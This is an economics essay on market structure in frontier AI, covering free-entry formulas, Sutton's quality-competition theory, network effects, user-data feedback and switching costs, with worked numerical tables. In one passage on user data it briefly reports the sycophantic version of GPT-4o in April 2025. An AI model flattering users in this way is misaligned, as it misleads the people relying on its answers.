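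A stable cartel would also produce a ratio near one, so the ratio alone does not prove that prices are competitive. To check, Bresnahan and Reiss telephoned tire dealers in the winter of 1990 and asked the price of a common size of tire. After adjustment for brand, mileage rating and local wages, prices were about 8 per cent lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices around San Jose, where there were many dealers, were another 20 per cent lower. Prices had therefore levelled off in towns with three to five dealers while still above the competitive level.

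These findings may not carry over to frontier AI. The five trades sell fairly uniform services. Car dealers, whose products differ, were an exception. The fourth dealer needed a much larger market than the third, probably because it was typically a second General Motors dealer and so a close substitute for one already there. *Entry and Competition in Differentiated Products Markets* (Schaumans and Verboven, 2011) proposes a way to adjust the method for products that differ. *Market Size and Competition*, a later study by Grant, Kesternich and colleagues, reports a "hump-shaped" result, so the quick levelling-off may not hold even for local trades in general.

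Sunk costs are a bigger problem. Ellison notes that many of the towns were shrinking, and a firm that has already paid to enter may stay in a market it would not enter today. The number of firms in a market can therefore depend on its history. Suppose that $4 billion of the $10 billion fixed cost is sunk for existing firms but not for newcomers. If a $100 billion market had three firms, a fourth would not enter, because it would earn only $6.25 billion. But if the market already had four firms, all four would stay, because each would earn more than the $6 billion it could save by leaving.

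### The natural monopoly dispute

Much of the disagreement about whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly can be put in terms of S and F. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has high fixed costs for training and low marginal costs for answering queries, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as a system handles more of them. Goldstein and Salib quote his conclusion that such applications "seem computationally subadditive". They also cite a related 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, which evaluates whether the market for foundation models meets the conditions for natural monopoly.

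Korinek and Vipra emphasise growth in costs. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for training frontier models has risen about 3.1-fold a year. If S is constant, the formula implies that N falls by a factor of √3.1, or 43 per cent, each year, so a market with room for ten firms has room for only three two years later. They think a realisation of this sort played an important role in the 2024 takeovers of Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. But S has not been constant, and they say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster.

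Goldstein and Salib reply that the size of F matters only relative to demand. They put the training cost of GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and that of GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion. They compare these costs with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion and inference costs of about $5 billion. They write that a market with those figures does not have "exclusionary fixed costs".

They are right about the ratio, at least as a guide to the number of firms, although by the strict definition a market with a fixed cost and constant marginal cost is a natural monopoly at any level of demand. Even if OpenAI's revenue were the whole market, an F of $1 billion would give √13, which rounds down to three firms. But $1 billion is the cost of one training run, whereas F is a yearly cost that also includes failed experiments, researchers' salaries and work on the next model. Korinek and Vipra similarly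 note that published estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in a footnote that frontier companies run at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to research, development and growth. If a company with their figures of $13 billion in revenue and $5 billion in inference costs loses money, its other costs must exceed $8 billion. Part of that pays for expansion, which a company could cut and still stay in the market. The inference figure also comes from a July 2024 press report, so the true cost in 2025 was probably higher and the remainder smaller. The table therefore includes a middle value of $4 billion. For a larger market, it uses Menlo Ventures' estimate that American companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025.

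| Yearly fixed cost | Firms if S = $13 billion | Firms if S = $37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (one training run) | 3 | 6 |
| $4 billion | 1 | 3 |
| $8 billion | 1 | 2 |

So the argument that fixed costs are small relative to demand depends heavily on leaving out research. Rough figures for late 2026 support this. Anthropic's computing costs, excluding serving customers, were at least $6.5 billion in the third quarter, or $26 billion a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of $108 billion. With these figures, the formula gives two firms, even if Google's AI revenue adds $40 billion a year. But this result depends on Cournot pricing, and at Anthropic's reported margin the same revenue would support three or more firms.

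Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that the cost of reaching any given level of capability is falling. They cite an estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate F falls by almost two-thirds a year, and with S constant the number of firms that could sell a model of that capability would rise by 68 per cent a year. Korinek and Vipra's estimate is of the cost of training the best model, which has been rising. The two trends are compatible because they concern different products, and a market can have many sellers of last year's capability but only two or three of this year's. The commercially important factor is how much more buyers will pay for this year's capability.

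Their argument about capacity limits applies less well to AI developers. Once a ping-pong-ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. But a developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips, not a second training run, because it can copy the trained model onto new machines at almost no cost. Airlines and power plants, their other examples, can't expand by copying in this way.

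Goldstein and Salib also treat falling prices as evidence against monopoly. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens at its release in April 2025, and its more capable successor GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August. That is good evidence of competition at the time, but in the free-entry model lower margins also mean that the market can support fewer firms. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four companies each have $10 trillion in revenue and charge barely more than the marginal cost of running their models, which leaves each with about $100 billion. If that margin has to cover training, all four can survive only if the fixed cost of training, F, is below 1 per cent of a company's revenue. Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation leads to models that cost a trillion dollars to train by the end of this decade.

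Even if the market can support several developers, it may not be better off with them. Free entry can produce too many firms, because an entrant gains from the sales it takes from rivals, but society does not. Ellison describes Berry and Waldfogel's 1999 study of American radio, which found 2,509 stations where 649 would have been efficient. New stations mostly took listeners from old ones, and the efficient number would have reduced fixed costs from $5.0 billion to $1.1 billion. The study assumed that all listeners' attention was identical to advertisers, which guaranteed a finding of too many stations, so the data could determine only the size of the excess. Goldstein and Salib accept that rival training runs duplicate some spending, but argue that the innovation they produce is worth much more.

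### When the market grows faster than the fixed cost

N rises when revenue (S) grows faster than the cost of staying in the market (F) and falls when revenue grows more slowly. If S grows by a factor of G and F by a factor of H over a year, N changes by a factor of √(G/H).

With S again at $100 billion and F at $10 billion, the market can support three firms. If F then grows 3.1-fold in a year and S grows fivefold, roughly the rate Menlo reported for enterprise AI spending in the year to September 2026, S/F rises from 10 to 16.1 and the market has room for a fourth firm. If S instead only doubles, S/F falls to 6.5 and only two firms can cover their costs, so one has to leave even though revenue has doubled. The 3.1-fold figure describes training runs up to 2024, so this example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

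Expected growth also affects the number of firms before the growth happens. Collard-Wexler warns that models based on current profits can be very misleading for businesses such as search engines, where much of the value of entering comes from expected market growth. Korinek and Vipra explain the many entrants into AI in the same way. A developer that expects S to grow fivefold may reasonably enter before the market is large enough to cover the developer's costs, so the number of firms can exceed √(S/F) while investors share that expectation. If the market then grows less than expected, several firms may find at about the same time that it is too small for them all.

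Neither growth rate can continue indefinitely because, as Korinek and Vipra observe, no sector can outgrow the economy for ever. If F eventually stopped rising while S kept growing, the formula would allow an unlimited number of firms. That holds only if F does not depend on S. *Market entry* (Schrimpf, 2024) summarises Sutton's result that when firms choose how much to spend, the number of firms levels off however large the market becomes.

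## What happens when firms compete by spending more on quality?

Developers choose much of F themselves, although the free-entry model treats it as given. A developer can train a larger model or run more experiments than it needs to, because a better model wins customers. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose its size. John Sutton worked out the consequences in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). If firms can raise quality through sunk spending and enough buyers will switch to a better product, each firm spends more as the market grows, and the extra revenue pays for research or advertising instead of supporting additional firms.

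Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster. In Sutton's theory the two grow together, because a larger market leads firms to spend more on quality.

### The simple case

Sutton's simplest model adds quality to the Cournot model in which buyers' total spending is fixed. Firm i's product has quality uᵢ, and buyers pick whichever product offers the most quality per dollar. All products that sell must therefore offer the same quality per dollar, so a product that is 10 per cent better sells for 10 per cent more.

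It helps to think of the firms as selling units of quality at a common price P. Supplying one such unit costs firm i only c/uᵢ, so better quality works like a lower running cost. As in the earlier Cournot model, a firm's market share sᵢ equals its margin:

sᵢ = 1 − c/(uᵢP)

The shares of all N firms add up to one, which means that c/P = (N − 1)/Σ(1/uⱼ), where the sum runs over all firms, firm i included. Substituting this gives

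sᵢ = 1 − (N − 1)/Σ(uᵢ/uⱼ)

The firm's revenue is sᵢS and it keeps a fraction sᵢ of that, so its profit before sunk costs is

S[1 − (N − 1)/Σ(uᵢ/uⱼ)]²

With equal qualities every ratio is 1, and the expression shrinks to the familiar S/N².

A firm must spend F = a·u^β to reach quality u, where a is a constant. The cost exponent β is the percentage by which spending must rise to raise a product's value to buyers by one per cent, so quality is more expensive to improve when β is high.

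Suppose S is $100 billion, β is 4 and three firms have equal quality. Each has $11.1 billion left after running costs. If one of them improves its product by 1 per cent, its share rises from 33.3 to 33.8 per cent and it gains about $0.3 billion. The improvement raises its sunk spending, F, by 4 per cent, which is worth paying as long as F is below about $7.4 billion. The other firms reason the same way, so each spends about $7.4 billion and none ends up with better quality than the others, but each still makes $3.7 billion. With a fourth firm, each would have $6.25 billion left after running costs, but competition would push sunk spending to about $7.0 billion, so the fourth firm stays out.

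When S grows to $1 trillion, a 1 per cent improvement is worth ten times as much, so each firm spends $74 billion and a fourth firm would again lose money. If F had stayed at $10 billion, the square-root formula would have given ten firms.

For any N, a firm stops raising quality when the cost of a small proportional improvement equals the gain from it:

βF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Free entry drives profit to zero, so F = S/N². Putting this into the first equation cancels S, and what remains is

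N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

In the model, the number of firms depends only on β. Each firm earns revenue of S/N and spends S/N² on sunk costs, which is 1/N of its revenue.

| β | Spending needed to double quality | N | Whole firms | Sunk spending (per cent of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 | 2 | 38 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.7 | 3 | 27 |
| 8 | 256 times | 5.8 | 5 | 17 |

The last column corresponds to the fractional N. With a whole number of firms, the firms keep some profit, so the three in the example spend 22 per cent of revenue, not 27.

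When quality is expensive (high β), a firm gains very little by outspending its rivals, so firms stop raising their spending early, which leaves enough revenue to support more of them.

### A growing market can lose a firm

Real firms also pay a basic cost of entry before they buy any extra quality. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through Sutton's model with this cost included. In their example, the entry cost is 101, in arbitrary money units, and β is 2. Until the market size reaches about 1,000, extra quality is unprofitable and the number of firms follows the square-root formula. After that, firms invest in quality and their number slowly falls towards the 2.6 in the table. If only whole firms are counted, a third firm can break even in their equations only while the market size is between about 910 and 1,320. In larger markets, the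 escalating spending on quality is more than a third firm can earn.

Buyers are still better off. Ford and Stern measure buyers' welfare by quality per dollar, and in their example, when the market grows from 1,000 to 10,000, prices rise by about a tenth and quality roughly triples. The example uses only one set of parameter values, and the measure leaves out any harm from concentration other than price, such as the political power that worries Korinek and Vipra. But it means that a rising HHI in a growing market is poor evidence that customers are losing out.

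### How much depends on the assumptions?

The formula depends on many assumptions. Firms are identical, sell one product each and compete by choosing quantities, as in Cournot's model. Buyers' total spending is fixed, however good the products become, and they all agree on which product is better. Higher quality does not raise marginal cost, and β is the same at every level of quality. The formula also assumes that each firm pays the full cost of its own quality, whereas AI developers can wait and reach last year's capability for much less.

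In *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of Sutton's 1991 book, Stewart agrees with Sutton that results from game theory are too sensitive to details like these. Fariñas (2009), in *El análisis de la estructura de los mercados*, describes Sutton's remedy, the "bounds approach", which keeps only predictions that hold under every reasonable specification of the model. Here the approach predicts only a lower limit on concentration, and actual concentration can be anywhere above it.

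The argument behind that limit, which Sutton developed in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), doesn't assume Cournot competition. Suppose that a firm offering twice the quality of the best existing product could always earn 20 per cent of the market's total sales, S, before sunk costs, and that β is 2, so doubling quality costs four times what the best existing firm spent. If the largest firm has only 4 per cent of sales, no firm can have spent more than 4 per cent of S without losing money. A newcomer could then spend at most 16 per cent of S to earn 20 per cent, so some firm would enter. Entry of this kind stops being profitable only when the largest firm has at least 5 per cent of sales, and this threshold again doesn't depend on S.

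If the largest firm has a 5 per cent share, the market could consist of twenty equal firms, whereas the formula with β = 2 gives 2.6 firms. So the claim that very large markets need not fragment is fairly robust, but the numbers in the table are not.

### A limit that comes from price competition alone

In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) found a different limit, which would hold even if entry were almost free. They took the firms' qualities as given and looked only at prices.

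In their model each buyer has a budget Y, purchases at most one unit, and gets a benefit of u(Y − p) from a product of quality u at price p. Buyers with larger budgets will therefore pay more for quality. Take two products with qualities u₁ < u₂ and, for simplicity, no running costs. A buyer with budget t is indifferent between them when u₁(t − p₁) = u₂(t − p₂), which gives

t = rp₂ − (r − 1)p₁, with r = u₂/(u₂ − u₁)

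The better firm sells to every budget from t up to the largest, b. If budgets are spread evenly, its most profitable price satisfies b − t = rp₂. Since p₁ cannot be negative, rp₂ is at least t, so b is at least 2t. The best firm therefore serves everyone whose budget is more than half the largest. The next firm loses customers on both sides when it raises its price, and by the same reasoning, its richest customer's budget must be more than twice its poorest customer's.

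If budgets run from $40,000 to $120,000, the firm with the best product takes at least everyone above $60,000. A second firm would reach down to $30,000 or below, so the two would cover every buyer and a third could not sell anything at a price above zero. If the largest budget is 30 times the smallest, there is room for at most five firms. These limits stay the same if there are more buyers or if entry is cheaper.

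With running costs, the limit holds provided that all buyers would rank the products in the same strict order if each sold at its own unit running cost. Shaked and Sutton expect this condition to hold in industries where better quality comes mainly from research and adds little to the cost of each unit. They also show that if some buyers would prefer a cheaper, weaker product even at cost, new firms can always enter between existing ones, and that if some buyers are indifferent at cost, as a buyer with no money is among free products, firms can keep entering with worse and worse products.

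The condition probably fails across the whole AI market. Zhang reports a price of $0.59 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. If a fifth of that covers running costs, as Anthropic's overall gross margin suggests, a price that only covered those costs would still be about 12 cents. That is six times the price of DeepSeek's most popular model, and many buyers with easy tasks would choose the cheaper one. The condition is more plausible among the best few models, if their running costs are similar. It becomes less plausible as developers improve answers by using more computing on each one, because higher quality then raises marginal cost.

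The limit also doesn't apply to firms that sell identical products at cost. Any number of them can exist alongside a few firms with better products. Companies that host the same open-weight model are roughly in this position.

### Two AI developers that choose capability, then price

Gui and Dai (2026) apply this kind of price competition to AI in *Power Couple?*, a paper on whether AI's demand for electricity will encourage renewable energy. In one extension of their model, two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. A buyer values capability x at θ′x^λ, where θ′ is spread evenly across buyers from zero to some maximum, and λ measures how fast value rises with capability. The energy needed to reach capability x is proportional to x^(1+α). The cost of that energy doesn't depend on the number of buyers, so it serves as F.

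Let v₁ and v₂ be what the keenest buyer would pay for the better and the weaker model. Gui and Dai's equilibrium prices are then

p₁ = 2v₁(v₁ − v₂)/(4v₁ − v₂) and p₂ = v₂(v₁ − v₂)/(4v₁ − v₂)

Both prices include the gap v₁ − v₂ as a factor, so they fall to zero when the weaker developer catches up. The table shows this for a leader whose model is worth $100 to the buyer who values it most.

| Value of the follower's model | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's revenue per potential buyer | Follower's revenue per potential buyer |
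|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follower | $50.00 | – | $25.00 | – |
| $50 | $28.57 | $7.14 | $16.33 | $2.04 |
| $90 | $6.45 | $2.90 | $4.16 | $0.94 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower that raises the value of its model from $50 to $90 loses more than half of its revenue, even before paying for the improvement. It earns more by staying well behind the leader and selling cheaply to less demanding buyers.

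The choice of capability is too complicated to solve by algebra, so Gui and Dai ran numerical experiments. Only one developer survives when the market's potential is small, but two can survive when it is larger. In their version based on American data, once the potential exceeds $170.5 billion, both developers raise capability so far that they rely partly on fossil power. Competition reduces what each gains from extra capability, but not by enough to prevent this in a market of that size.

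Gui and Dai allow for only two developers, so their model cannot show whether a third would enter. In their model, prices also fall almost to zero when the leading AI models are nearly equal in capability, as they were in late 2024. This matches the thin margins of that time but not Anthropic's high margin in 2026. Some buyers must therefore prefer one developer's model for reasons other than general capability, or find switching inconvenient.

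### What would β be for AI?

Nobody has a usable estimate of β, so the numbers in this part are illustrative. If doubling its yearly spending lets a developer offer a model that buyers value 10 per cent more, then 1.1^β = 2, so β is about 7.3 and Sutton's formula gives an N of about 5.5. If doubling the spending adds 20 per cent, β is 3.8 and N is 3.6.

| Added value from doubling spending (per cent) | β | N | Whole firms |
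|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2 |

(The first row rounds down to eight because N is just under nine.)

Scaling laws describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more computing power to train it. They don't give β, because β depends on what buyers will pay, and the same technical improvement can be worth very different amounts. Suppose that doubling its spending lets a developer raise its model's success rate on each step of a task from 98 to 99 per cent, and that buyers pay in proportion to finished tasks. If the task has a single step, its value to buyers rises by about 1 per cent, so β is about 68 and the market has room for about 36 firms. If the task has 50 steps that must all succeed, the success rate for the whole task rises from 36 to 61 per cent, so β is about 1.4 and the market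 has room for two firms.

So if AI moves from answering single questions to carrying out long tasks, the theory suggests that the market will have fewer frontier developers, even if the scaling laws don't change. This applies only while models remain unreliable at longer tasks. Once a model nearly always succeeds, further spending can add little value, and β rises again.

In Gui and Dai's model, raising capability by 1 per cent takes (1 + α) per cent more energy and adds λ per cent to buyers' willingness to pay. If spending is proportional to energy, then β = (1 + α)/λ. Gui and Dai estimate 1 + α at 2.47 and λ for the United States at 3.46. Those estimates would make β about 0.7 and N about 1.8, which means a single firm.

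This number deserves almost no weight. The estimate of λ is based on three yearly observations, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −19.3 to 26.2. Gui and Dai use private investment in AI as a stand-in for what buyers would pay, but investment also rose because the number of potential buyers grew, which pushes λ up and β down. Their energy figures cover everything that data centres do. They acknowledge these limits and treat the results as scenarios. They also note that many studies document the power law linking computing to performance, while no comparable evidence supports the exponent for market value.

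Another approach is to work backwards from what developers spend. Anthropic's computing costs, excluding the cost of serving customers, were at least 38 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The formula gives 38 per cent when β = 2 and N = 2.6. This match is probably a coincidence, because the model also predicts a margin of 1/N, or 38 per cent, which is less than half the margin Anthropic reported. Anthropic also spends partly in expectation of a much larger market, which makes its sunk spending look high relative to current sales.

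### Evidence from groceries

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Fariñas, six did hardly any advertising and fourteen advertised heavily. Advertising is the endogenous sunk cost here, since it raises what buyers will pay for a brand and a firm cannot get the money back. The theory predicts that as markets get larger, the lowest level of concentration will keep falling in the industries that advertise little, but will stop falling at some point in those that advertise heavily.

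Sutton also wrote a history of each industry to check whether concentration arose the way the theory describes. Frozen food in the United States attracted many firms when it began to develop in the 1930s. The firms then competed by spending more and more on advertising, which squeezed the profits of middle-ranking firms and left a small group with strong brands. Salt and sugar became concentrated in some countries without this kind of competition. Their products were uniform, their plants were expensive relative to the size of the market, and when demand fell, price cuts led to closures and mergers. High concentration is therefore not enough to establish that endogenous sunk costs are at work, and one also has to know whether spending rose as the market grew.

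A later test comes from American supermarkets. Ellickson (2007), in *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, argues that they compete by offering more variety in every store, which requires heavy investment in distribution systems. Ellickson used store and warehouse locations to divide nearly the entire United States into 51 separate markets. In each market, whether large or small, four to six firms took most of the sales. Larger markets had more firms in total, but the additional ones were a fringe of low-quality stores.

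This is good evidence because the 51 markets share the same technology and differ mainly in size. Tests in other industries have mostly, though not always, supported the theory. Frontier AI has one large market instead of 51, so nobody can run the same comparison on it. But it has a similar fringe. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models, while two developers received 86 per cent of business spending on API access in Menlo Ventures' survey. Counting sellers would therefore miss the concentration at the top, as it would in supermarkets.

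### Separate niches

Spending more on quality is profitable only if a better product wins customers across much of the market. Sutton's 1998 book, which extends the theory to industries that spend heavily on research, shows that more firms can survive when the market consists of niches that need different research.

In the earlier example, a firm that doubled the best existing quality could earn 20 per cent of total sales, so the largest firm had to have at least 5 per cent. If the market has five equal niches and research for one is useless in the others, the same effort earns 20 per cent of one niche's sales, or 4 per cent of total sales, so the largest firm's minimum share falls to 1 per cent.

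The formula for N then applies to each niche separately. An undivided $100 billion market with β = 4 holds three firms. Split into five niches of $20 billion, it can hold fifteen, three in each. The HHI for the whole market would be 667, well below the American agencies' threshold of 1,800, but a buyer in any one niche would still face only three sellers.

Niches protect specialists only as long as developing one general model doesn't save much money over developing a separate model for each niche. In each $20 billion niche, the three specialists would spend about $1.5 billion apiece on quality. Suppose a generalist enters all five niches and matches their quality, and the specialists don't respond. As the fourth firm in each niche, it would have $1.25 billion left after running costs, or $6.25 billion in total. Five separate research programmes would cost it $7.4 billion. If a single general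 model can serve all five niches for 16 per cent less than that, entry is profitable and the niches start to merge into one market.

For text and code models, the savings are probably much larger than 16 per cent, because fine-tuning a general model for each use is cheap. Anthropic leads both in business API spending and in spending on programming at OpenRouter. This is consistent with the same research serving both, but it is weak evidence because programming makes up so much of the API market. Separate niches are more likely for models that need different kinds of data and research, as models that control robots or design proteins may. Even these specialists become vulnerable once a general model is good enough at the same work.

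## Can user data, network effects and switching costs tip the market to one firm?

In Sutton's models, a firm wins customers with a better product or a lower price, and its size gives it no further advantage. Network effects make size itself attractive to customers. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses markets with these effects. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. Network effects can also be indirect, as when more owners of a video-game console attract more games, which in turn attract more owners.

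### How accidents can pick the winner

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) concerns buyers who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer supplier A by $20, half prefer supplier B by $20, and each customer a supplier already has makes its product worth $1 more.

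The first buyers follow their own tastes, so the lead shifts at random, as if a coin toss decided each sale. Once one supplier is more than 20 customers ahead, its size outweighs anyone's taste, and every later buyer chooses it. The market tips this way after 441 customers on average, and either supplier is equally likely to win. If each existing customer adds only 10 cents to the product's value, the market still tips, but after about 40,000 customers.

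Arthur concluded that nobody could predict the winner from the usual facts about supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily dislodge it. The winner may also be the worse technology. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), points out that this can happen even if every buyer chooses rationally, presumably because early buyers have no reason to consider how their choices affect later buyers.

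Expectations can tip a market even without an accident. A buyer who commits to a product for years cares how many people will use it later, so a widespread belief that one product will win can make it win. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* describes the contest between two videodisc formats, Blu-ray and HD-DVD, in which many customers waited to buy a player until they could see which format would win.

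The example assumes that buyers choose once and that the benefits of size never run out. Neither assumption fits AI very well. A company that pays for a model by the token, for instance, can choose again next month.

### How strong does the preference for size have to be?

Suppose two suppliers have shares s and 1 − s, and users choose again in every round. Each user values a supplier at γ times its current share, plus a personal taste that varies from user to user. Under a standard assumption about how tastes vary (the logit model), the market settles where

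s = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(2s − 1)))

The term 2s − 1 is the first supplier's lead. γ measures how much users care about size relative to how much their tastes differ, so it halves if tastes become twice as varied.

An even split always satisfies the equation, but it may not last. Near s = ½, each round multiplies a supplier's lead by γ/2, so the lead shrinks if γ is below 2 and grows if γ is above 2. At γ = 3, a supplier that starts with 52 per cent has 53 per cent after one round, 64 after five and 91 after ten, and the market settles near 93 to 7. At γ = 1.8, the same four-point lead shrinks to less than one and a half points after ten rounds.

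A supplier stuck with the small share can escape if its product becomes good enough. The last column of the table gives the percentage of users who would have to prefer its product, if both suppliers were the same size, before the market tipped the other way.

| γ | Small lead multiplied each round by | Final shares (per cent) | Preference needed to overturn the leader (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
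| 1.8 | 0.9 | 50 and 50 | – |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 86 and 14 | 54 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93 and 7 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 98 and 2 | 74 |

In Korinek and Vipra's ranking from late 2024, the best developer's answers were preferred to those of the fourth-placed developer 57.7 per cent of the time. If preferences between answers are a fair guide to preferences between products, a rival with that advantage would displace the leader at γ = 2.5 but not at γ = 3. So even after a market for AI models had tipped to one firm, a rival could take it over by releasing a clearly better model, unless γ was well above the level needed for tipping.

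Multihoming weakens the effect. Suppose 40 per cent of users divide their use equally between the two suppliers. They add the same amount to each supplier's size, so only the other 60 per cent can make one supplier larger than the other. If γ is 3, its effective value falls to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the market does not tip. At the same γ, the market will not tip if more than a third of users divide their use this way.

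### A measured case: video-game consoles

A firm may lead a market because its product is better or cheaper, so its market share alone does not measure tipping. In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (2008; journal version 2010), Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta therefore compared the leader's expected share with the share it would have had if network effects were weaker. Nobody can observe the second share, so they simulated it with a model.

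The study models the competition between Sony's PlayStation and Nintendo's N64 in the 1990s. Each month, consumers without a console either buy one or wait, depending on current prices and on the prices and games they expect later. The number of games for a console rises with its number of owners. Sony and Nintendo set prices knowing that a sale now will bring more games later. Dubé and colleagues estimated consumers' tastes and the supply of games from market data, took production costs from industry estimates, and simulated the first 25 months 5,000 times.

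After 25 months, the larger console had 59 per cent of owners when consumers cared about games a quarter as much as estimated, and 83 per cent when they cared as much as estimated. Indirect network effects therefore added about 23 percentage points to the leader's share.

Network effects also changed which console won. Nintendo's N64, which cost $122 to make against $147 for Sony's PlayStation, won every simulation with weaker network effects. With network effects at full strength, the PlayStation won 84 per cent of simulations, because it attracted more games for any given number of owners. By June 1997, according to Chicago Booth, the PlayStation had 285 games and the N64 had 17.

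Tipping appeared suddenly, as in the γ model, with no sign of it even at three-quarters of the network effect's estimated strength. When Dubé and colleagues made the two consoles identical, the larger one's expected share was about 50 per cent at a quarter of the estimated strength and 83 per cent at full strength.

The 23-point figure depends on how patient consumers are, which the study had to assume. In the main results, consumers value a benefit one month away at 90 per cent of the same benefit today. If they value it at 80 per cent, the tipping disappears. The model also allows each consumer only one console. If many households owned both, the estimate is probably too high, because owning both weakens network effects.

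Prices give a rough indication of whether AI developers think they are in a contest like this. When network effects are strong in the console model, firms sell below cost at first because early customers attract later ones. AI prices were close to running costs in late 2024, but ordinary price competition between similar models would explain that equally well. Anthropic's high margin in 2026 suggests that it did not expect the market to tip soon through network effects, since it would probably have charged less if it had. Free consumer chatbots fit this kind of pricing better, although they may just be a way to find paying customers.

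### Does user data give the leader a growing advantage?

People who expect the AI market to tip usually cite data feedback. The economists Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller modeled two competing firms and showed that the market tips under mild conditions if data about users lowers the cost of improving quality. Once the market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate.

Whether user data can tip the market to one firm depends heavily on how quickly additional data stops being useful. Suppose a model trained on D million useful interactions has a quality of 100 × D/(D + 10), and the leader always has three times as much data as the follower.

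| Leader's data (millions) | Follower's data (millions) | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| 9 | 3 | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| 30 | 10 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 30 | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| 300 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 6 |

The leader's quality advantage grows at first. It later shrinks, even though the leader is adding far more data than the follower, because both are approaching the same limit on quality. Quickly diminishing returns therefore favour the follower, provided it can stay in business long enough to collect the data. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a blog post for which the economist Joshua Gans had Claude summarise his own survey of the subject, says that a startup can use the feedback loop to catch up with an incumbent, but first has to get its system into use.

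Goldstein and Salib think the loop is already weak for frontier models. Until late 2024, they write, developers made progress mostly by training on ever more human-written text. Reinforcement learning has since become the most important method. A model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Developers now compete to build many good problems and virtual environments where models can work on them. Goldstein and Salib consider user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant" for this purpose.

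They add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. They take the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to deal with in April 2025 as a sign that the returns to such data eventually turn negative. But that example involves approval ratings, and AI agents are beginning to produce large quantities of a different kind of data, records of whether a model's work succeeded.

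An agent that repairs a program leaves a record of the problem, the steps it tried, and whether the repair passed its tests or a person had to correct it. This record is close to what reinforcement learning needs. The developer whose agents do the most work would collect the most problems, including many its engineers would not have thought of. For many kinds of office work, such data is probably still scarce, so developers may be in the upper rows of the table, where a lead in data produces a bigger lead in quality.

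Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again as reinforcement learning spreads to more tasks. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. But they doubt this person would really be a user, since the developer might have to pay for the lessons. A developer with few customers could then buy the same experience. They also think well-designed rewards may be scarcer than data.

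Access to the records is another obstacle. A business can refuse to let its AI supplier train on records of its work, and it usually keeps a copy that it could offer to a rival developer. The makers of programming tools and other applications also see many of the same records.

The loop should have appeared first in programming, where agents do so much of the work and tests make success easy to check. A strong loop should have enlarged Anthropic's lead there, but Anthropic's share of programming spending on OpenRouter roughly halved between January and November 2026. This decline doesn't rule out the loop, because OpenRouter carries only part of Anthropic's business and the benefits of data may take longer than a few months to show. But it suggests that work records have so far mattered less than whatever let rivals catch up.

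### Applications and tools built around a model

The AI equivalent of a console game is an application that works with only one developer's models. If customers chose a model for its applications, and programmers wrote applications for the model with the most customers, the market could tip as the console market did.

Most applications are much easier to move to another model than a console game is to move to another console. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) lists software, such as LangChain and LiteLLM, that sits between an application and its models and lets a programmer replace one model with another. Routers such as OpenRouter go further and offer all their models through a common interface. Even closed models are often available from more than one supplier. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company can adopt it without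 changing its cloud supplier.

Besanson expects dependence on a single developer to persist where a product relies on one model's special features, on how much text it can take in at once, or on a version fine-tuned for the product. This dependence ties individual customers to a developer, but it creates a network effect only if it also makes the developer more attractive to others, for example because more programmers know its tools or more companies sell add-ons for them. A common interface weakens this effect because an add-on written for it works with every model that uses it.

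Application makers also have a reason to want a second supplier, because developers compete with them. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, competes with programming tools that use Anthropic's own models. In Besanson's economic model, a developer can gain by giving rival applications slower or less capable service, but it loses their payments if they leave. The easier it is for them to leave, the less the developer gains from degrading their service. The model has only one developer, so it cannot show how competition between several would change this.

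A developer can also use an older product's network effects to attract AI customers. Gans warns that an inferior AI can be hard to displace if it is part of a platform with strong network effects. Google's office software may be an example. Colleagues benefit from using the same documents and calendars, and Gemini comes with the software, so Google could gain AI customers even if Gemini itself doesn't become more useful as more people use it.

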